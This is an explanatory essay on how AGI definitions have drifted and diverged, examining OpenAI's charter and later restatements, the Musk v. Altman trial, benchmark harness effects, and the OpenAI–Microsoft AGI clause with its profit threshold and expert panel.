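# How institutional definitions of AGI have shifted, and whether claims about AGI can be settled

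## What it means to settle a claim about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike programs that do one kind of thing, such as play chess. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build it. There is no agreed definition beyond this rough idea. Companies, researchers and forecasters have written definitions that measure different things, and some have revised their own. In 2026, prominent people in the industry began to say that AGI is already here. Whether they are right depends partly on what AI systems can do and partly on what "AGI" means, and arguments about AGI easily shift between these two questions.

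### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Because they only had to be "usable", a system capable of this work could count as AGI even if no army or factory ever used it.

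The phrase then had a second, separate birth. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. (He dates the book to 2005; IBM dates it to 2007.)

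The rival name was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's hypothesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided that philosophical dispute and had the further appeal of echoing the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But it didn't specify how general a system had to be. Goertzel admitted that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* (2024), thinks the new name replaced strong AI with something vaguer.

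A loosely defined term was good enough for a small group of researchers who wanted their field to aim higher. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment, so a loose definition is less clearly good enough now.

### Claims that can and cannot be settled

A claim is resolvable if people who disagree about it could settle it by a procedure they agreed on beforehand. Suppose two neighbours bet on whether the weather station at Heathrow will record at least one millimetre of rain on 1 June. They can settle the bet on 2 June by looking up the figure, even if they disagree about everything else in meteorology.

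Now suppose the neighbours bet on whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will "expand to London". FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for people who write forecasting questions, uses this example. Expanding could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these happen months apart. When the press release comes out, one neighbour can honestly ask for the money and the other can honestly refuse to pay.

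Forecasters use what they call the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough to settle. A question passes if a clairvoyant, who can see the future but will not guess at the question's meaning, could answer it at once. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as a doubtful case. "Will there be AGI by 2030?" is no better, because a clairvoyant who could foresee every test score and redundancy notice up to 2030 would still have to ask what the questioner meant by AGI.

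Vague claims can benefit the people who make them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, remarked in a class that Edge (2015) published that high-status pundits learn to appear to make risky predictions without doing so. They give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can score them. Vagueness can also hurt the speaker. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of getting "any significant market share". The forecast looks badly wrong, but as Shortform notes in its summary of a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the wording is too loose to judge. Ballmer did not specify how much share would be significant, or in which market.

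Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which the questions that one can settle with complete clarity tend to concern small things, while the ones that policymakers care about are hard to settle. For AGI, a bet on whether a given model will score above 90% on a named test by December can be settled clearly, but the loser can still argue that the test never had much to do with general intelligence. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which deals with forecasts of catastrophe, recommends a portfolio that includes both kinds of question.

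Tetlock suggests narrowing the gap by bundling many small questions, so that each answer shifts the odds on the big one. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that the small events might not add up to the big one. Tetlock agreed that they need not, and claimed only that they tip a debate one way or the other. He also mentions Drazen Prelec's idea of asking people to predict what a panel of experts will conclude on a set date, with the panel's consensus standing in for the definition that nobody has. This settles bets, but strictly it establishes only what the panel thinks, so someone who distrusts the panel can lose the bet without changing her mind about AGI.

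### When the meaning moves

Even a carefully worded claim about AGI cannot be settled if the meaning of "AGI" changes. Definitional drift occurs when one institution changes what it means by AGI, or what it counts as AGI, over time. Definitional divergence occurs when different institutions use the term to mean different things at the same time.

Musser's interviews show that individuals also disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that it arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the early AGI community, thinks current systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. The two men are judging the same systems and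 might well agree about what each one can do.

Drift is harder to demonstrate. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes a narrowing across the field. At first AGI had to do any task a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind, most people limited this to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. This suggests drift, but the same pattern would appear if newcomers with narrower definitions had outnumbered earlier researchers, without anyone changing their own. Showing drift requires the same institution's words or practice at two dates. The definitions also haven't all moved in one direction. Musser recalls that the field used to redraw the boundary with each advance to keep machines on the far side of it, whereas the leading labs have lately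 been trying to erase it. Meanwhile, many people have come to say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is a higher standard.

Changing a definition is not wrong in itself. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the open replacement of an unclear concept by a more exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to serve the same purpose, more exact, more fruitful, and, once it met those demands, as simple as possible. Brun (2016) calls this re-engineering and cites the mineralogists who, following Friedrich Mohs, count one mineral as harder than another if the first scratches the second.

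METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does something similar on a small scale. It notes that definitions vary, lists several, and states which meaning it will use for the rest of the document. Even readers who dislike that choice know what the document means by AGI.

When the meaning of AGI drifts, no one announces the change, and this causes problems for older claims. Critics may score a forecast by a different meaning from the one the forecaster used. A company's promise to do something "when AGI arrives" may fall due earlier or later than the people who relied on it had reason to expect. So when someone proposes a new definition, it is worth checking whether they say what it replaces and whether they still judge old claims by the old meaning.

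### Five questions to ask of a definition

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, which humans they use for comparison, how much of the domain a system must cover, what the test conditions are, and who decides and when.

The first issue is whether a definition measures capability, which is what a system can do when tested, or deployment, which is what people use it for. A system might pass every professional exam while firms hold back from using it because of liability, price or habit, and a company might hand a whole department to software that is mediocre but cheap. A definition based on jobs replaced or money earned concerns deployment. Gubrud's definition concerned capability, but testing capability still requires choosing what to test. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large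 language models were general but barely articulate. Exams are also an imperfect guide to capability on the job. David Rein of METR told Science News in 2025 that a high score on the bar exam carried few guarantees of expert work in messy real conditions.

Whether an AI matches human ability depends on which humans it is compared with. No single person could meet the standard of "any task a human can do", which describes a composite of the best surgeon, the best translator and so on. More modest comparison groups also involve choices, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows. ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests, and in the third the player must work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions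 among those who completed each level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. A group of puzzle champions would presumably have set a tougher standard, but this baseline is already somewhat tougher than "the average person", because each level's median excludes people who did not complete that level.

Nothing is totally general, so a definition also has to specify which work counts (physical work, or only work at a computer) and how much of it a system must be able to do (all, nearly all or most). This threshold matters because AI systems are jagged, meaning they are very strong in some abilities and very weak in others. Language models that could answer doctoral-level science questions used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6% on the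 hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The spread in these scores is only weak evidence of jaggedness, because the tests differ in difficulty and 41% on a very hard test might be better than most people would score. A jagged system can pass if the definition lets its strengths make up for its weaknesses, but it will fail if it has to reach the threshold in every ability.

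Test conditions can greatly change a model's score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's games with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. The first harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The run with the second harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. These are the best results for each harness, at different reasoning-effort settings; with both at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

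Readers rarely see such details. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the stricter harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

The conditions should also cover tools and cost. In another set-up, Astra could write and run its own code. ARC Prize cautions that its human players had no such help, so that result reflects the model and its tools together. A definition that omits cost treats results with very different costs as the same achievement. The human players cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. On an earlier ARC test, according to Science News, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

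Lambert argues that no regulator or academic community stands behind the term AGI, so nobody can control what others take it to mean. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, says that there is no generally accepted empirical test. The decision about whether a system counts as AGI therefore falls to whoever a particular arrangement names, which might be the developer, a panel, a court or the people who run a prediction market. Some of these have a financial stake in the answer. A judge who picks the criteria after seeing the results can also justify almost any decision.

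### One invented system

Imagine a system called Orrin, about which everyone accepts the following figures. Independent testers give it 200 tasks from office jobs, with a web browser, a code interpreter and a full day for each task. Orrin does 184 of them (92%) at least as well as the median office worker and matches experienced specialists on 88 (44%). Without tools and with ten minutes per task, it matches the median worker on only 110 (55%). It can do none of a further 100 tasks that involve physical work. Employers have so far given it 6% of the working hours in those office jobs.

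Suppose "AGI" means reaching 90%, and the testers apply that rule and announce the verdict on 1 March. The table changes one answer at a time and keeps the other four the same.

| Question | Answer that makes Orrin AGI | Changed answer | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Tasks it can do: 92% | Working hours it has taken over | 6%: not AGI |
| Against which humans? | The median office worker: 92% | Experienced specialists | 44%: not AGI |
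| Over how much of the domain? | 200 office tasks: 92% | Office and physical tasks, 300 in all | 61%: not AGI |
| Under what conditions? | Tools and a full day: 92% | No tools, ten minutes | 55%: not AGI |
| Who decides, and when? | The testers, by the rule, on 1 March | A panel of nine that needs six votes and splits five to four that day | Not AGI |

Each row is a resolvable claim about the same machine, Orrin. Two people could accept every figure here and still disagree about whether Orrin is AGI, and no further test of Orrin would settle the disagreement. They would have to agree on the five answers, preferably before anyone had seen the scores, because afterwards each would know which answers supported the conclusion they wanted.

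## OpenAI's charter definition and its restatements

The most quoted definition of AGI is probably the one in OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. The charter states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's articles of incorporation from December 2015 gave the same purpose, but the passage quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) doesn't define AGI.

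The definition's wording matters because the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, and estimating that chance requires knowing what would count as success.

OpenAI's charter does not specify a test for AGI or who would judge whether it had been achieved. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, however, made money depend on the term "AGI", and for that, as the programmer Simon Willison writes, "you need something a little more concrete". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) describes how the companies moved from a profit figure of about $100 billion to a panel of experts. OpenAI added neither to the charter.

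### Two readings of every phrase

The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" could mean that a system finishes assigned work alone, or that it runs without a boss. A system that takes on a programming job on Monday and delivers it on Wednesday without help, but still needs someone to choose its jobs and check its results, is highly autonomous only in the first sense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an agent that falls between the two in *Three Observations* (2025), a post on his blog. He imagined software that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but with "lots of human supervision and direction".

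"Outperform" could refer to quality alone or to value for money. A translation system whose work is slightly worse than a professional's, at a hundredth of the price, would fall short on quality, but many customers would choose it. Even on quality alone the word is strict, because it excludes systems that only match humans. Orrin, the invented office system described earlier, did 92% of its office tasks at least as well as the median worker, but that figure doesn't show how many it did better. The word also leaves open whether the charter concerns capability or deployment, so a system that could beat human bookkeepers but that nobody uses might or might not count.

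The "humans" might be typical workers in each job or the best ones. A system that drafts contracts better than the median lawyer but worse than the leading specialists outperforms humans only in the first sense. It is also unclear which tools the humans may use. A system might easily beat an accountant who works alone and still lose to one who uses the same system. Improving the system doesn't make the second accountant much easier to beat, because her results improve too.

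"Most" can mean more than half or nearly all. A system that outperforms humans at 60% of the relevant work satisfies only the first meaning.

Cooking and childcare at home have economic value, so "economically valuable work" can include unpaid work. Suppose households do 50 hours of unpaid work for every 100 hours of paid work, and a system outperforms people in 60 of the paid hours and none of the unpaid ones. It then outperforms them at most paid work, but at only 40% of all work.

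The plural "systems" is also a problem because it might cover a thousand narrow programs that together do most jobs, although none of them is general. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft avoided this by using the singular. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial at which the contract became public, quote its definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Under this wording, the thousand programs would not count unless they formed one system.

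### Most of what?

Even if everyone agreed that "most" means more than half, they would still have to choose what to take half of. Suppose that work done at a computer makes up 40% of all working hours in some economy and, because it pays better, 60% of all wages. A system outperforms humans at 90% of this work, whether one counts it in hours or in wages, and at none of the physical work. (The figures are invented.)

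| Share of what? | Calculation | Result | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working hours | 90% of 40% | 36% | No |
| All wages | 90% of 60% | 54% | Yes |
| Computer-based work only | 90% of 100% | 90% | Yes |

The choice of measure also determines what kind of progress would change the verdict. If work is counted in hours, perfect performance at computer-based work would bring the system to only 40%, so it would also have to outperform people at nearly a quarter of physical work. If work is counted in wages, the system crosses the threshold once it can do five-sixths of computer-based work, even if it can do no physical work. The third measure excludes physical work. Many people in the field now do this, but nothing in the charter's wording provides for it.

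The wage result also depends on the 90% holding for pay as well as for time. If the 10% of computer hours that the system can't handle are the best paid and earn a quarter of all computer wages, the system's share of wages falls to 75% of 60%, or 45%. It would then no longer count as AGI, even though its abilities are the same.

These differences would affect the charter's promise to help a rival. Someone who counts wages could conclude that a competitor's next model will probably reach AGI within two years, so OpenAI should stop competing. Someone else who counts hours could accept the same forecast of what the model will do and see no reason to stop.

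### The list of valuable work changes

A harder problem is that automating work can change its share of the economy's value. In the example, the system can do work for which employers pay 54 of every 100 dollars in wages. Suppose they hand all of it over and its price falls by nine-tenths, to 5.4 dollars. If nobody buys more of it and spending on other work stays at 46 dollars, the total is now 51.4 dollars and the system's share is about 10.5%. The system's work no longer makes up "most" of the total, only because it became cheaper. If customers respond to the lower price by buying ten times as much, the share returns to 54%, so whether the system meets the definition would depend on how much demand grows when the price falls.

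Counting only the work that people still do would bias the comparison towards humans, because people tend to leave jobs that machines do better and more cheaply.

One remedy is to fix the list of jobs at a date, such as when OpenAI published the charter. That makes the claim easier to settle, but the list becomes less relevant every year. Most people worked on farms in 1800, so by a list of that year's jobs, tractors and combine harvesters would count as major progress towards AGI, if we ignore their need for drivers. Android Headlines' *Defining AGI has become a problem, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says* reports that Altman also objects to defining AGI by the amount of work it does, partly because the nature of work keeps changing.

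### New wordings, same charter

Willison found the charter's text unchanged since at least March 2019, and the charter still contained the definition in June 2026. Outside the charter, OpenAI has described AGI in several other ways.

One restatement came in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that an AGI would be able to master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and to master more fields than any one human. He compared it to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. World experts are a much tougher comparison group than the charter's unspecified "humans". But this version may require much less breadth, since a system that had mastered a dozen sciences would exceed any one human without doing most of the economy's work. "Tool" also fits poorly with the charter's "highly autonomous".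 The contract of the same year used the charter's wording, so OpenAI was describing AGI differently to the public and to its investor.

In February 2023, OpenAI kept its mission sentence but replaced the definition of AGI inside it with "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" (*Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023). The new definition measures intelligence instead of work, and it drops autonomy, economic value and the qualifier "most". "Generally" could mean "in every area" or just "usually". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that cannot do physical work might be generally smarter than humans and still fail the charter's test if work is measured in hours. Competent but unimaginative robots might take over most jobs without being smarter than any human.

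OpenAI did not present the 2023 wording as a replacement for the charter's definition. The same post mentions the charter's promise to assist other projects, which suggests that the charter was still in force, presumably with its own definition. But the new wording wasn't a slip, since OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* also used it in April 2024. OpenAI's website therefore had two definitions of AGI at that time.

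OpenAI's expectations of what AGI would do to the world also changed. In an August 2018 term sheet, included in The Verge's collection of trial exhibits, OpenAI warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In December 2024 Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people think and that it would matter much less. AGI could get built, he said, and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024) took this as a lower standard. Altman may have lowered the standard, or he may have kept it and changed his forecast, expecting AGI to arrive as a capability that employers take years to use. His remark does not fit well with a deployment reading of the charter, because the world could hardly go on in mostly the same way if AI had already taken over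 most economically valuable work.

### Altman's wordings in 2025

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI had used at least three definitions by then. TIME quoted the post and explained AGI using the charter's definition, which is the natural reading, though "traditionally" suggests that Altman might now understand the term differently. In the same passage, which Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart?* (2025) quotes at more length, he predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. That would fall far short of the charter's definition, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most work.

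Altman also tried to move people away from asking whether a system is AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him saying of OpenAI's five levels of progress that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would show more specifically how far AI had come. In the same interview, he said a new model had scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, above what he said was the pass mark of 85%, and the PYMNTS headline described the model as passing an "AGI threshold". The charter sets no such threshold, and its definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work rather than puzzles.

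In *Three Observations*, which followed in February, Altman conceded that the term is weakly defined. In broad terms, he wrote, "we mean" a system that can handle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Almost every part of this definition is weaker than the charter's. The system has to match humans, not outperform them, and only in many fields instead of across most work. It doesn't have to be autonomous, and the problems it handles needn't be ones people would pay to have solved. A system that equals ordinary professionals in thirty fields out of several hundred would meet this definition but not the charter's. The definition also sets no endpoint, because problems can keep getting more complex indefinitely.

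This is the best evidence that OpenAI's definition drifted, because Altman was writing about what "we mean" and not just making a prediction. It isn't conclusive, since he was writing loosely in a blog post and added a footnote saying he didn't intend to alter or interpret the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. But the footnote covers only that relationship and doesn't reconcile the new wording with the charter. Outside readers were left with two current meanings of AGI, the charter's and Altman's looser one.

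By the summer he was treating the question as unimportant. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him at a technology conference in June as saying that people define AGI differently and "the same person often will define it differently". In August CNBC asked him whether GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, had brought the world closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied, in the interview that Newsio (2025) reposted. The Daily Upside's *Big Tech’s AGI dreams overshadowed by smaller, in-demand AI advances* adds his reason, that the definition doesn't really matter because models keep getting more capable and people will rely on them for more things. This answers none of the five questions, and because it describes continuous improvement without a threshold, it sets no date by which a promise about AGI must be met.

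Yet Altman still used the term to judge models. He said GPT-5 was not AGI because it could not keep learning once it was in use, as Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* reports. Continual learning is not in the charter, though it may well be necessary for doing most jobs, since people learn at work all the time. That is a prediction about what meeting the charter's standard will take, and a system that met the standard without continual learning would disprove it. If continual learning were instead part of the definition, that system would not count as AGI however well it worked. Altman has also suggested that AGI may have come and gone with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

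### How news reports reword the definition

Journalists usually have only one clause to explain AGI, and that clause often changes the charter's meaning. The day after OpenAI published the charter, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition correctly and then explained that OpenAI wanted to make machines "smarter than people". OpenAI described AGI in much the same way five years later.

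Single words make a large difference to the definition. The Verge describes AGI as AI that can "equal or surpass" human intelligence, so matching it is enough. AP describes technology that "surpasses humans at many tasks", and with "many" in place of the charter's "most", an ordinary laptop would qualify. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) attributes a similar "many" to the charter itself. The CNBC story covers more tasks, describing AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but doesn't require the AI to perform them better than humans.

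The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds "for the benefit of all humanity" to the definition, inside the quotation marks. Under that wording, a harmful system could never be AGI, no matter what it could do, and OpenAI would by definition fulfil its mission of making AGI beneficial.

### New principles and a trial in 2026

In early April 2026, an OpenAI event page, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), described the company as still governed by its nonprofit and "its original charter". On 26 April the company published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but leaves out the charter's definition of AGI. It uses the abbreviation "AGI" twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. The statement does not mention the charter and includes nothing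 like the charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

heise online's headline says that OpenAI redefined its mission, which goes too far, since the mission is the one part that Altman carried over. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. He did not explain whether the new principles replace the charter's or stand beside them.

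On 27 April, the day after Altman's statement, a trial began that might have produced an authoritative reading of the charter. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that an earlier suit, which Musk filed in 2024, asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", which would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. Musk dropped that suit before any court ruled on the question.

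The charter was Exhibit 24 in the 2026 trial. In press accounts, the testimony closest to addressing its definition of AGI came from Musk. Asked to describe AGI, he said it is when AI becomes "as smart as any human" and that this point was close, AP reported. His answer concerns intelligence rather than work. It is also ambiguous, because "any human" could mean a human picked at random or the smartest one alive. Altman testified about control, saying the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to Fortune (2026).

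The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the case focused on broken promises and told the jury it was not a technical case. On the day of the closing arguments, The Information observed that AGI had been present throughout the trial but had "eluded direct discussion". The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew of the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late. A jury could accept that defence without deciding what AGI means. Musk said he would appeal.

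## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft could not avoid deciding what AGI means as easily as the jury did, because for almost seven years their agreements gave them different rights before and after AGI. People usually call these terms the AGI clause, although they covered licences, revenue and exclusivity, and the companies rewrote them several times. The companies announced some of the terms and others came out at the trial, but the most famous one, a profit figure of about $100 billion, comes from a press report about documents that OpenAI had sent to investors.

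### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 was the first of three totalling $13 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it needed money for computing power but that building a product would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. Microsoft's early agreements gave it no interest in anything OpenAI made after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

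Suppose OpenAI had built a model that could do most office work. Microsoft could have licensed it and sold it to customers if it counted as pre-AGI, but would have got nothing if it counted as AGI, even though its money and supercomputers had helped build it. An early declaration of AGI would have hurt Microsoft badly. It would also have reduced OpenAI's licensing revenue, which Brockman said was meant to fund the work on AGI. A late declaration would have let Microsoft sell technology that the clause existed to keep from it. According to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, the purpose of the clause was to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI.

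The 2019 contract became a public trial exhibit in May 2026. It is 36 pages long, according to a short news item from that month, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract used the charter's definition of AGI, so it had nearly all of the charter's ambiguities, which someone had to resolve.

### OpenAI's board as judge

OpenAI wrote on a web page about its structure that "the board determines when we've attained AGI," a "statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. This was the nonprofit's board, which had six members according to Fanatical Futurist (2023). Once the board decided that a system was AGI, that system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (IP is intellectual property). The current version of the page, OpenAI's *Our structure*, contains neither statement.

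Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI's board could decide whether AGI had been reached. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, writes that OpenAI alone could decide. The technology writer M.G. Siegler writes that the board had to consult Microsoft, but still calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest.

Under this version, the two companies could settle whether AGI had arrived for the purposes of their contract by checking whether the board had declared it. But the board had no published test to apply. Faced with Orrin, the invented office system, it could have used the charter's wording to justify declaring AGI, because Orrin equals the median worker on 92% of tasks, or to justify waiting, because Orrin equals specialists on only 44%.

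The nonprofit's directors were arguably a reasonable choice of judge, because their role was to protect the mission and they had less reason than the executives or Microsoft to think about money. But their independence had limits. In November 2023 the board voted 4–0 to fire Altman. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, hundreds of them said they would leave, and five days after the firing the board voted to take Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board, testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. The dispute wasn't about declaring AGI, but a board that could not keep Altman out would probably have struggled to cut off the company that supplied OpenAI's computers.

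Musk's 2024 lawsuit would have had a judge, rather than OpenAI's board, decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous", as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk dropped it, so it remains unclear whether a court would have been willing to declare GPT-4 AGI when the board had not.

### The $100 billion figure

In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a much more concrete criterion. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

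The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as an investment term than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its backers' returns, and the earliest investors, whose cap was 100 times their investment, could earn roughly $100 billion in total. Tying AGI to that sum protected them from losing the technology before it was good enough to earn them their full returns. The definition therefore depended on a financial arrangement. If OpenAI had agreed to caps twice as high, the same system would have had to be able to earn about $200 billion to count as AGI.

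Reports of the $100 billion figure differ on whether a system must actually earn the profits. Heise describes a model that counts as AGI once it "generates" at least $100 billion in profit, which an accountant could check. The Information's wording requires only the "ability to generate" the profits, which turns the test into a forecast. Suppose OpenAI's finance team expects a new system to earn $12 billion a year for ten years, or $120 billion in total. Microsoft's analysts expect rivals to push prices down, so they forecast $7 billion a year, or $70 billion. The teams agree about what the system can do, but they disagree about whether it is AGI because they disagree about competition. Waiting ten years might not settle the matter, because if the profits came to $70 billion, OpenAI could say that the system had been able to earn more and that the company had priced it badly.

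The quoted passage also gives no period for counting profits, so any product with a steady profit could eventually reach $100 billion. At $1 billion a year, it would take a century.

The phrase "only when" makes the profit test necessary, but doesn't establish that passing it is enough. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes two conditions. The systems must outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. On that reading, OpenAI would not have AGI under the contract if it failed to reach $100 billion, but if it succeeded, the parties would still be arguing over "most" and "outperform". Many people took the figure to be the whole definition. If it were, a very profitable program with limited abilities could count as AGI, and a much more capable one might not if competitors with equally good systems kept prices low.

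The profit test made an early declaration of AGI much harder, which suited Microsoft. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make no annual profit until 2029. If it made a profit of $10 billion every year from then on, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2038. OpenAI therefore risked having to license a system to Microsoft even after everybody recognised it as AGI.

The leak is hard to reconcile with other reporting. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But two months earlier the New York Times, as summarised by Heise, had reported that Microsoft would lose access at AGI, and Piedmont Exedra says Microsoft's rights after AGI date from 2025. Nolan adds that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model. A firm $100 billion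 threshold should have prevented such a declaration. Perhaps Microsoft feared a generous reading of "ability", or perhaps the profit test did not govern every right in the agreement. It is impossible to tell without the text of the 2023 agreement.

### A panel to check the declaration

The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025, as part of the deal that let OpenAI convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to its mission as well as to its shareholders. OpenAI (2025) wrote that once it declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. The new terms also made a declaration of AGI less consequential, because Microsoft secured its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

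Several other rights still changed at AGI, and they did not all favour the same side.

| Term from October 2025 | When it ended | Who gained if AGI came early |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft sees OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's licence is exclusive, and its Azure cloud is the exclusive host of OpenAI's API (a connection for other companies' software), except for US national security customers | At "AGI" | OpenAI |
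| Limits on computing power for any AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP | Apparently when OpenAI declared AGI | Microsoft |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from the following April, puts the revenue share at 20%. If OpenAI took in $30 billion in a year (an invented figure), it would owe Microsoft $6 billion, so bringing the panel's verdict forward by a year would save it that much. Microsoft would lose somewhat less overall, because it held about 27% of OpenAI after the deal. If each dollar OpenAI kept raised the company's value by a dollar, Microsoft would get back about $1.6 billion through its shares and lose about $4.4 billion.

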